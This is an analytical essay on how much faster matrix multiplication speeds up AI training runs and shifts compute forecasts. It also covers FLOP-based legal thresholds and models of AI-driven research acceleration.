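After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out long tasks. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and a training update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generation usually takes most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) found that generation took 49% of the average step's time on ordinary tasks and 58% on tasks with long reasoning, and it cites earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a range of 58–71% for Qwen2.5-7B.

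A model generates text one token at a time and must read its weights from memory again for each token. If the chip works on M answers at once, it performs about 2M operations for each weight it reads. An H100 can do 591 operations in the time it takes to read one 16-bit number, so with fewer than about 300 answers the matrix products are memory-bound. A fast multiplication scheme would then add memory traffic, which limits the speed, to save arithmetic, which doesn't.

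Generating more answers at once helps only up to a point. Each answer needs its own cache of results for earlier tokens. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains that reading these caches can eventually take most of the time, or that the caches can fill the memory first. *SortedRL* (2026) also names memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed.

The number of answers in progress also shrinks during each step. In one Llama 3.1 8B step from *EfficientRollout*, 99% of the answers finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. For three quarters of that time, the chips were working on at most 1% of the answers, which is about the worst case for a fast scheme.

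Suppose that generation takes 65% of a reinforcement learning step and that matrix products take 60% of the rest. Then f is 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21, and making the products 10% faster shortens the step by 1.9%. The saving would be slightly larger if the model had to read long prompts or tool outputs, because it can process many of those tokens at once.

Some developers run generation and training on separate chips so that neither has to wait for the other. The Beam team did this because a typical answer took 12 minutes to generate, but about one training step in five included an answer that had taken more than six hours. With this arrangement, a faster training update saves chip time but doesn't necessarily shorten the run. If generation is the bottleneck, the run finishes earlier only if the developer moves some training chips to generation.

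### Three cases

The next table applies Amdahl's law to three values of f. We assume that the speedup covers every matrix product in the forward and backward passes, that the rest of the step takes as long as before, and that no communication overlaps with the products. "10% faster" means s = 1.1.

| Share f | Comparable run | Saving with products 10% faster | Saving with one level of Strassen, if additions took no time | Saving with 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
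|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Mixture-of-experts model with much communication or idle time | 2.7% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | Upper end for DeepSeek-V3 | 4.5% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | Llama-3 405B | 6.4% | 8.8% | 1.4% |

In the middle case, a 30-day run would finish about 33 hours earlier. If a scheme speeds up only the forward products, which are a third of the product arithmetic, the saving falls to about 1.5%. The last column gives the largest additional saving that AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme could provide to a developer who already uses two levels of Strassen's algorithm.

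The assumption about communication favors the fast scheme. Suppose a product takes 10 milliseconds and hides 9.5 milliseconds of communication. Making the product 10% faster cuts it to 9.1 milliseconds, but the chip then has to wait for the communication, so the step is only half a millisecond shorter. The extra memory traffic could also slow the communication. Even with ordinary kernels, Tao and colleagues found that running communication and computation together can slow the kernels by more than it saves.

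The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training provides a check on these values of f. It doubles the peak matrix rate of Nvidia's GB200, but in Nvidia's benchmark it made DeepSeek-V3 training only 22% faster. If the matrix products became twice as fast and nothing else changed, f was 0.36. This estimate is rough because shorter numbers also reduce memory traffic and communication, converting to them takes extra time, and small products don't reach double speed. Still, it suggests that the top or middle row is right for a model of this kind.

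### Whether engineers would rebalance the run

Amdahl's law assumes that the workload stays the same, but one could reasonably object that engineers would change it. With faster matrix products, they could use larger batches or wider layers. Matrix products would then make up more of the work, and the run would gain more from the speedup.

Developers can already make chips more efficient by using larger batches with the standard method. Kurzynski and colleagues measured about 30% lower throughput with one sequence per chip than with larger batches. Developers who haven't made this change usually can't fit the intermediate results in memory or already have a large enough total batch. Above the critical batch size, doubling the tokens per update no longer halves the number of updates a model needs, so part of the extra computation is wasted. If the total batch is fixed, putting more tokens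 on each chip means fewer chips work at once, and the run takes longer. Larger batches also can't get the backward products of the dense K2 model past break-even on an H100.

Wider layers would raise f. Doubling all the widths in a model makes its matrix products take four times as long, but only doubles the time for operations such as normalisation. If the rest of the step scales like normalisation, f rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and a 10% faster product saves 6.1% of the step time instead of 4.5%. But the wider model takes three times as long per token. A developer might want it because it is more capable, but wouldn't choose it for the larger percentage saving.

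Model design has been moving away from large dense layers. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, mixture-of-experts models cost about a tenth as much to train as dense models of the same quality, even though their matrix products are smaller and take up less of the training time. Going back to large dense layers to get a 10% faster matrix product would add far more to training costs than it saved.

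A simple Cobb–Douglas model from economics gives a sense of how much rebalancing could add. Here we assume that the current design is already the best one for current speeds, and that engineers can trade time in matrix products for other time so freely that products always keep the same share f. The best achievable time is then 1/s^f instead of 1 − f + f/s. For f = 0.5 and s = 1.1, the saving rises from 4.55% to 4.65%. The extra saving is small because a small change in speed barely changes the best design.

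The objection is much stronger for large speedups. If matrix products became ten times as fast, at f = 0.5 the run would take 55% of its old time under Amdahl's law and 32% under the model with rebalancing. No fast scheme for grids of practical size comes close to a tenfold speedup.

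## How far a shorter run moves a forecast

If matrix products take half of a training run's time and become 10% faster, a developer can finish a 30-day run 33 hours early, or train for the full 30 days and perform 4.8% more operations. The extra operations matter more for a forecast, because forecasters extrapolate the amount of compute in the largest runs. Developers also seem to prefer the extra operations. Epoch AI found that the largest runs were getting about 1.5 times longer each year, even as chips became faster.

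### From a speedup to a number of days

Suppose that training compute grows by a factor g each year, so that after t years it is C₀ × g^t. A speedup by a factor s multiplies this by s, and s can be written as a power of g:

s × C₀ × g^t = C₀ × g^(t + ln(s)/ln(g))

The right side is the old trend at a later date. Developers therefore reach every level of compute earlier by

**shift in years = ln(s) ÷ ln(g)**

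For 4.8% more operations and fivefold annual growth, the shift is 0.0465 ÷ 1.609 = 0.029 years, or about 11 days.

### How fast compute and efficiency grow

The growth of raw training compute is fairly well established. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The usual figure used to be a little lower. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated 4.1-fold annual growth for notable models since 2010 and described the recent trend as four- to fivefold. Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) that growth would slow to about 3.5-fold a year.

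Efficiency is much harder to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that seem to agree, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every six to eight months, or falling three- to fourfold a year, but other methods give very different answers.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of training recipes and public datasets from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a line through the models that had reached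 each capability level with the least compute so far.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Small models, fixed data and size |
| Patel and Han | 1.9× (calculated from the six-year gains) | Small models, including better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Individual innovations, extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) | Statistical model of published language models |
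| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | Personal guess, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Least compute needed to match existing models, 2023–2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes catching up with a capability that some model already has. A developer can do that with little compute by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output), but distillation doesn't help the leading developer reach a new level. A forecast of when AI will first be able to do something should therefore use a lower rate than MIRI's.

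The statistics are also shaky. The 3× estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Ho, an author of the 3× study, calls the objection potentially devastating. His own guess is higher partly because it includes post-training, for which there is little public data.

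Another problem is that the measured growth in efficiency depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs, an older type of network, grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary dense transformers stays at a factor of two.

### What each gain is worth

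In the next table, the three middle columns apply the formula to a speedup of the whole run. The 5× column uses raw compute, and the other two multiply it by an efficiency gain of 3× or 10× a year. The last column assumes that the speedup applies only to matrix products and that these take half of the run's time.

| Gain | s | 5× a year | 15× a year | 50× a year | Products only, 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
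| 1% shorter run | 1.010 | 2.3 days | 1.4 days | 0.9 days | – |
| 48 multiplications instead of 49 | 1.021 | 4.7 days | 2.8 days | 1.9 days | 2.3 days |
| 10% faster | 1.100 | 22 days | 13 days | 9 days | 11 days |
| Strassen's full 12.5% reduction | 1.143 | 30 days | 18 days | 12 days | 15 days |
| Half the time | 2 | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months | 2.1 months |
| Ten times as fast | 10 | 17 months | 10 months | 7 months | 4.5 months |

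The 1% row is for AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, the only gain in the table that a developer has reported for a large training run. The rows for 48 multiplications and for Strassen's scheme are upper limits because they assume that additions and memory traffic take no time. Strassen's scheme usually slows training down on an H100, which would make the shift negative.

The uncertainty in raw compute growth makes little difference. Across Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold, a 10% gain moves a forecast by 19 to 25 days. The uncertainty in efficiency matters more, with a shift of 6 to 15 days across Ho's interval.

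However, multiplying the two growth rates may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency growth they reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit increases with scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. If they are right, a faster kernel provides more compute, and the larger run also makes better use of those two changes. With their figures, a 10% gain is equivalent to about 21 days, close to the 22 days for raw compute, whereas multiplying 5 by 2.1 gives 15 days. If most efficiency growth comes from scale, the 5× column is therefore a better guide than it looks.

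### A level effect

Faster matrix multiplication has a level effect: it moves the trend earlier by a fixed time without changing its slope. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 10% gain lets developers reach each later level of compute 22 days early, whether that level was due in 2027 or 2035. A growth effect would need a further 10% gain every year on top of the existing trend. That would raise the annual growth factor g from 5 to 5.5, and the lead would grow by 22 days each year, reaching three and a half months after five years.

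Schemes for small matrices can't keep producing gains like that. In ordinary arithmetic, the 4×4 record took 56 years to fall from 49 multiplications to 48, and OpenAI's November proof that the exponent can't be lower than 9/4 rules out 4×4 schemes with fewer than 23. Switching from the standard method to a 23-multiplication scheme, if one exists, would move a forecast by less than eight months, even if additions took no time and the run did nothing but multiply matrices.

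A given gain brings a forecast forward by fewer days when the background trend is faster, because the trend would have produced the same improvement sooner. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 0.44% a day and takes 22 days to rise by 10%. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises by 0.74% a day, and a 10% rise takes 13 days.

If training compute grew more slowly, the same efficiency gain would equal more days of growth. At Redwood Research's rate of 3.5-fold a year, a 10% gain would equal 28 days. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If growth in the largest runs eventually slowed to that 2.5-fold rate, a 10% gain would equal 38 days.

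Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, so hardware progress matches the gain from a 10% faster training run in 87 days. Forecasters can ignore a gain of this size, but engineers have good reason to pursue it because it saves the developer about $90 million on a run that costs $1 billion.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

The growth rates in the table cover several years, but the most recent data suggest that one part of AI progress has become much faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed that developers use this measure for shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code.

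Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it did in five years at the old rate.

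Applying this to the table requires converting loss into effective compute. Over a modest range, each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by roughly the same amount. (Over a wide range, each successive doubling lowers it by less, which makes the acceleration more surprising.) If the loss falls 7.1 times as fast, there are then 7.1 times as many doublings a year, and a given gain is worth about a seventh as many days. In the 15× column, a 10% gain would be worth less than two days instead of 13, and a halving would be worth 13 days instead of three months.

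Taken literally, though, this would mean that effective compute growth jumped from fifteenfold a year to more than 200-million-fold, which is not believable. The error comes from assuming that OpenAI's pretraining followed the industry's trend before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute only doubled each year in that period, the new rate would be about 140-fold a year, and a 10% gain would equal seven days of growth. The doubling is only an assumption, but it puts the result near the table's 50× column.

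A more ordinary explanation would leave the table as it is. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. On this account, the acceleration is a level effect, and the loss should go back to falling more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. The timing fits, but less than a year of data is available after the break, which is too little to tell catching up from a lasting change.

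The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the published figures don't correct for the change, they could understate the earlier progress and overstate the acceleration. The held-out sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement.

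Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's capability index, which is based on tests of finished models, has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. A forecaster who extrapolates that index has no reason to divide the table's entries by seven.

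A faster matrix kernel can't explain the acceleration. If effective pretraining compute doubled each year before 2026, a 10% gain would lower the loss by about 0.003. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months.

### Three counts for the same run

Forecasters have to estimate training compute before they can extrapolate it, and they start either from parameters and tokens or from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation. A faster matrix multiplication scheme can make these two estimates disagree. A developer could also count the operations that the chips performed.

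Suppose a developer trains the 32-billion-parameter K2 model with one level of Strassen's scheme in every product of tokens and weights. Suppose also that these products normally take half of the run's time, the additions take no time, and utilisation with the standard method is 40%.

| Way of counting | Standard method | Strassen's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 4.24 × 10²⁴ | 4.24 × 10²⁴ |
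| Chip-hours × peak rate × 40% | 4.24 × 10²⁴ | 3.97 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations performed | 4.24 × 10²⁴ | 3.71 × 10²⁴ |

Apart from rounding errors, the model is the same in both columns, so an estimate of training compute based on its size and training data doesn't change. But an estimate based on chip-hours that assumes the usual 40% utilisation comes out 6% lower. Correcting it would mean assuming 42.7% instead, a figure outsiders usually have no way of knowing.

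A 6% error in a run's training compute has little effect on a trend, since it shifts one data point by only about 15 days if compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated growth at 4.27 times a year from chips, speed and training time, and 4.17 times a year from direct estimates of training compute, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A few runs with fast multiplication schemes wouldn't show up in data this imprecise.

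Combining sources that count differently is riskier. If a forecaster takes training compute from the operations performed and efficiency from studies that use parameters and tokens, a technique that speeds up training lowers the compute figure without raising the efficiency estimate, and the forecast wrongly moves later. With one level of Strassen's scheme, the error is 30 days if compute grows fivefold a year.

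### Legal thresholds

The method of counting operations matters more for laws that set a fixed threshold. If a general-purpose AI model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which brings additional obligations.

Training a model with a nominal count of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, calculated as six times parameters times tokens, would take about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations with one level of Strassen's scheme. If a limit of 10²⁵ applies to operations performed, the developer could get below it by changing a kernel, without making the model less capable. This would work for nominal counts up to 1.14 × 10²⁵, or up to 1.33 × 10²⁵ with AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme. Counting every matrix product as 2MNK operations, regardless of the kernel, would prevent this.

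Few models are close enough to the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations for this to matter. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, fifty times the limit. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs grow from 10²⁵ to 1.14 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. Smaller developers and cheaper models reach that range later.

Other details of how operations are counted can matter as much. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the usual rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the limit of 10²⁵, but it leaves out post-training and attention's products between tokens. If these add more than about 3% in total, the model is over the limit. Recomputing intermediate values in the backward pass, as the K2 Team did for its largest model, raises the operation count without improving the model.

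Better training methods weaken a fixed limit on training compute far more than fast matrix multiplication does. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can match the capability of a 10²⁵-operation model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations a year later. At that rate, the operations needed fall by 12.5% in 44 days.

### How forecasters treat kernel gains

Gundlach and colleagues write that many forecasts assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency, citing the scenario *AI 2027* and the economic model GATE as examples. Forecasts of this kind do not count faster kernels separately. Epoch AI's breakdown of training compute also leaves out utilisation, where a kernel gain would appear. Only 22 models had usable utilisation figures, which suggested growth of about 10% a year, with a 90% interval from zero to 20%.

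Leaving individual kernel speedups out of a forecast is reasonable if kernels keep improving at their usual pace. Training compute has grown partly because engineers kept using their chips more efficiently, so the trend already includes the effect of past kernel work. Epoch AI estimates that a 10% gain is about a year's normal improvement. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend and then moves the date by 22 days for a new kernel has probably counted the same gain twice, so only an unusually large gain should change the forecast.

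Such gains also appear small in Gundlach's speedrun data. From 2024 to 2026, almost all of the reduction in training time came from using fewer operations, and everything else contributed a factor of about 1.1. AI models estimated the operation counts for this analysis, so the split is approximate.

Software had improved more in the years before. In 2019, training GPT-2 XL, then OpenAI's largest language model, cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of about ten, and using fewer operations cut it by a factor of about three. The remaining factor of roughly 2.25 comes from better use of the chips, an improvement of about 18% a year. That rate is within Epoch AI's interval for utilisation, but Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

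Fast multiplication schemes need extra memory, so they make the largest runs harder to fit on a given set of chips. This weakens the objection that measuring only speed undervalues this kind of work. Gundlach argues, as do Patel and Han, that kernels such as FlashAttention were important mainly because they made much larger models and longer texts feasible, but FlashAttention does this by saving memory.

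Two researchers argued for shorter timelines in November 2026, a month after OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, but they cited a METR investigation of Anthropic rather than the proof. The investigation found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI's contribution to research was probably most of the reason they were still improving at that pace. Cotra (2026) relies on the investigation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls it a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner.

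It would be hard to tell from published dates whether a forecaster had also reacted to AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve or the 9/4 result. The 9/4 algorithms don't speed up any matrix product of practical size, so they give s = 1 and a shift of zero. AlphaEvolve's step from 49 multiplications to 48 shifts a forecast by less than five days at best. Many forecasts name only a year, and a run that is 10% faster brings the date forward by 22 days, which changes the year in about one case out of 17.

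## Whether such speedups can compound

Making a training run 10% faster brings a forecast date forward by about 22 days, but only once. The effect would be much larger if each gain helped AI systems find the next one, because small gains could then raise the growth rate of effective compute.

### The feedback argument

The argument runs in a circle:

1. An AI system finds a way to train models with fewer operations or in less time.
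2. The developer's chips then provide more effective compute.
3. The developer uses it to train a better AI system, or to run more copies of the existing one.
4. The better system, or the larger number of copies, finds further gains faster.

AlphaEvolve has been round this circle once. Gemini models proposed the edits to the tiling rule that shortened Gemini's own training by 1%.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model an extreme case of such compounding. In their scenario, AI systems take over all AI research, and better software then drives progress even without more chips. The outcome depends mainly on how much research speeds up when AI takes over, how quickly the returns to further research diminish, and how far software still is from its fundamental limits.

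### The condition for acceleration

A simplified version of such a model needs only two quantities. Let S be software efficiency, the factor by which better methods multiply the value of each operation, and let Q be all the research done so far. Suppose that

S = Q^r

The symbol r stands for the returns to research: each time Q doubles, S doubles r times. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. It therefore takes

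**2^(1/r) ÷ 2**

times as long as the previous doubling. Progress accelerates if this ratio is below 1, which requires r > 1. In other words, each doubling of research input has to yield more than one doubling of efficiency.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 16 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12 months |
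| 1.25 | 0.87 | 7 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months |

With r = 2, the doubling times add up to 41 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. That can't happen, so a realistic model also needs a limit on how good software can get.

Twice as many researchers may also do less than twice as much, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden include a parameter for this. If doubling the number of researchers raised research input only 1.5-fold, r would have to exceed 1.7 in the simple model.

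Earlier in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had estimated the returns to software research and argued that these returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden added more detailed estimates of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the second does not independently confirm the first. A 2023 model by Davidson also includes partial automation, hardware research and growth in spending on compute.

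### Experiments need compute too

Critics of the feedback argument reply that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, extra AI researchers must share the same computing capacity, so each can run fewer experiments.

The simple model can include experiment compute if research input equals researchers^a × experiment compute^(1 − a), with a between 0 and 1. If only the number of researchers grows with S, the condition for acceleration becomes a × r > 1.

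A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives a rough value for a. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. If either loss would reduce the team's research output equally, then 0.7^(1 − a) = 0.6^a, which gives a ≈ 0.41. Acceleration would then require r > 2.4 instead of r > 1. The same figures imply that agents raise the team's output by about 23%. These estimates rest on answers to a hypothetical question, but they suggest that the researchers value a given percentage of their compute more than the same percentage of their headcount.

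OpenAI's response to a security problem provides some further evidence that compute is scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the week after the restrictions, while increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI describes compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

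Defenders of the feedback argument can answer that better methods also make experiments less compute-intensive. If a test model needs half as many operations to reach a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the condition is again r > 1. But this works only if small or medium-sized tests are informative enough. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest runs, a more efficient method improves the model each test produces but doesn't let them run more tests.

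Faster matrix multiplication is less vulnerable to this objection than most other gains because it lets the same chips do more useful arithmetic in experiments of any size. But the gains are too small to keep the loop going.

### A few rounds of the loop

Suppose that AlphaEvolve's tiling rule gives Google 1% more compute, and that Google passes the full 1% on to the search for still faster kernels. How much comes back depends on two numbers. One is the returns r to that search, meaning that 1% more search makes the kernel r% faster. The other is f, the share of training time that the kernel takes. Each round's gain is then the previous round's gain multiplied by

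k = f × r

For Gemini, the reported speedups imply that f is about 5%. Even with r = 1, which is generous, k is only 0.05:

| Round | Gain in this round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| 3 | 0.0025% | 1.0525% |
| 4 | 0.000125% | 1.052625% |

Each round's gain is k times the previous one, so the gains add up to 1% ÷ (1 − k), or about 1.053%. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the first round equals 2.3 days of growth, and all later rounds together add about three hours.

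The speedup could also help the search by letting the developer train a better model. But training with 1% more compute would give the developer that model 2.3 days sooner than otherwise, and it would hardly be better at searching.

A kernel that handled every matrix product would have a larger k. If products take half of the training time, then when r = 1 each round's gain is half the previous one, and the gains add up to twice the first. Gains would grow from round to round only if r were above 2. That threshold would rise as products got faster, because they would take a smaller share of the training time. Once they were twice as fast, that share, f, would fall from a half to a third, and r would have to exceed 3.

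The history of small schemes suggests a far lower r. Going from 49 to 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices took 56 years and amounts to 0.03 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative search effort grew only 1,000-fold in that period, or ten doublings, r was 0.003. The true growth was probably larger, since computers alone became far more than 1,000 times as fast, and that would make r even lower. Schemes for other matrix sizes have improved by a few percent more, which still implies a very low r.

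### Gains that run out and gains that recur

Small schemes can be nearly exhausted as a source of speedups even though random-walk programs still find new ones every week. A hundred records of 2% each don't produce a sevenfold speedup, because a kernel uses only one scheme at a time for a given level of blocks. A better ⟨3,4,7⟩ scheme is therefore an alternative to the best 4×4 scheme. A program can use different schemes at successive levels, but that requires larger matrices and more memory traffic.

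The total speedup available from 4×4 schemes is also limited. OpenAI's second proof, from November 2026, showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at least 9/4, which rules out 4×4 schemes with fewer than 23 multiplications. If additions take no time, a scheme with 23 would take 36% as long as the standard method, which uses 64. If matrix products take half of the training time, the run would then be at most 1.47 times as fast. That would be a one-time gain equal to about three months of progress at fivefold annual growth, and nobody knows whether such a scheme exists.

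Kernel tuning is different because engineers have to repeat it for every new chip. The best tile sizes and numbers of buffers rarely carry over, so each generation of hardware makes new gains possible. But these gains mostly restore efficiency lost in switching chips. No kernel for the standard method can exceed 100% of a chip's peak rate, however often AI systems tune it.

Suppose kernels for a new chip start at 60% of its peak rate, and engineers steadily raise them to 80% over a year. An AI system that reached 80% on the first day would increase the output of matrix products by 14% over that year, and by nothing afterwards. The next chip would bring another 14% for a year. The developer would benefit, but the gain wouldn't grow from one generation to the next, and the existing compute trend already includes the engineers' slower improvements.

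A single innovation can sometimes speed up later progress as well as bring a one-off gain. Matrix multiplication schemes have produced nothing comparable to what Epoch AI found for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examines. In the best fit for those three, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models.

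### The discoveries as evidence of research ability

A large effect could more plausibly come from AI systems discovering better architectures, optimizers or training data, where there is far more to gain than in faster multiplication. A system that can discover a better multiplication scheme may also be able to make these discoveries. On this view, the 1% saving matters more as evidence of the system's abilities than for its direct effect on a training run.

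AlphaEvolve's work on 4×4 matrices directly supports this argument. The search program used gradient descent, and the language models' edits to it resemble the changes AI researchers make to improve a training method. OpenAI's proofs about the exponent required a different skill, finding new ideas in a field where experts had made only tiny advances for decades.

The potential gains are much larger than those from kernels, judging by what better data and models achieved in Patel and Han's experiments. If AI systems raised the annual improvement in efficiency from threefold to fourfold, effective compute would be 10% above the old trend after four months. That equals the gain from a 10% faster run, and the gap would keep widening.

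Some people close to the work think compounding has begun. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The Chinese news report *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (虎嗅网, 2026) states that OpenAI's coding agent Codex has contributed to insights about pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which could reflect either compounding or a one-time catch-up.

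Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November 2026 that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). He drew a parallel with mathematics, where groundbreaking results began with a model that had a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would drop from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. That makes 2027 a reasonable date for the lower loss, but the parallel between proving theorems and improving pretraining is still a conjecture.

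### How much research OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI has tried to measure this loop within the company. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish a researcher's task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

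The results also vary by type of work, as the next table shows. The last column is calculated by applying Amdahl's law to research, assuming that a task takes no human time if an agent completes it and as long as before if the agent fails.

| Type of task | Completed without human help | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% | 1.9-fold |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% | 1.5-fold |
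| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 4.8-fold |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% | 1.3-fold |

The figures for the two types of work cover August to mid-October. Of the four categories, code that runs and serves models is the closest to kernel engineering, and agents did worst on it, although AI systems do well on kernel benchmarks. A likely reason is that a benchmark kernel has to pass a fixed test, while serving code also has to work with the rest of a large and changing system.

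Suppose a researcher used to divide the day equally between monitoring runs and writing serving code. With agents, the same work would take 48% as long, and serving code would take up 78% of that time. Speeding up monitoring further would then save little time. OpenAI expects this to happen across its research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate becoming the main bottleneck.

The rise from 23% to 46% doesn't necessarily mean that agents became twice as good. OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes, that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. Success would rise even with the same agents if researchers learned to pass on only suitable tasks, while the figures would understate the improvement if researchers began assigning harder ones. Outside evidence points to real progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and concluded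 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Usage is also growing quickly. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. But higher spending can reflect more expensive models as well as more research, and it is weak evidence of results. In September, OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but noted that it also had much more compute than before. It thought that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

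### Cheap checks and costly experiments

The argument against drawing broad conclusions from the mathematical discoveries is that multiplication schemes are unusually easy to check. Adding up the terms of a 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices and comparing each cell with the tensor that defines the multiplication takes about 600,000 operations. The check is exact, and a scheme that passes is correct for matrices of any size. AlphaEvolve could therefore succeed even if nearly all the schemes it proposed were wrong.

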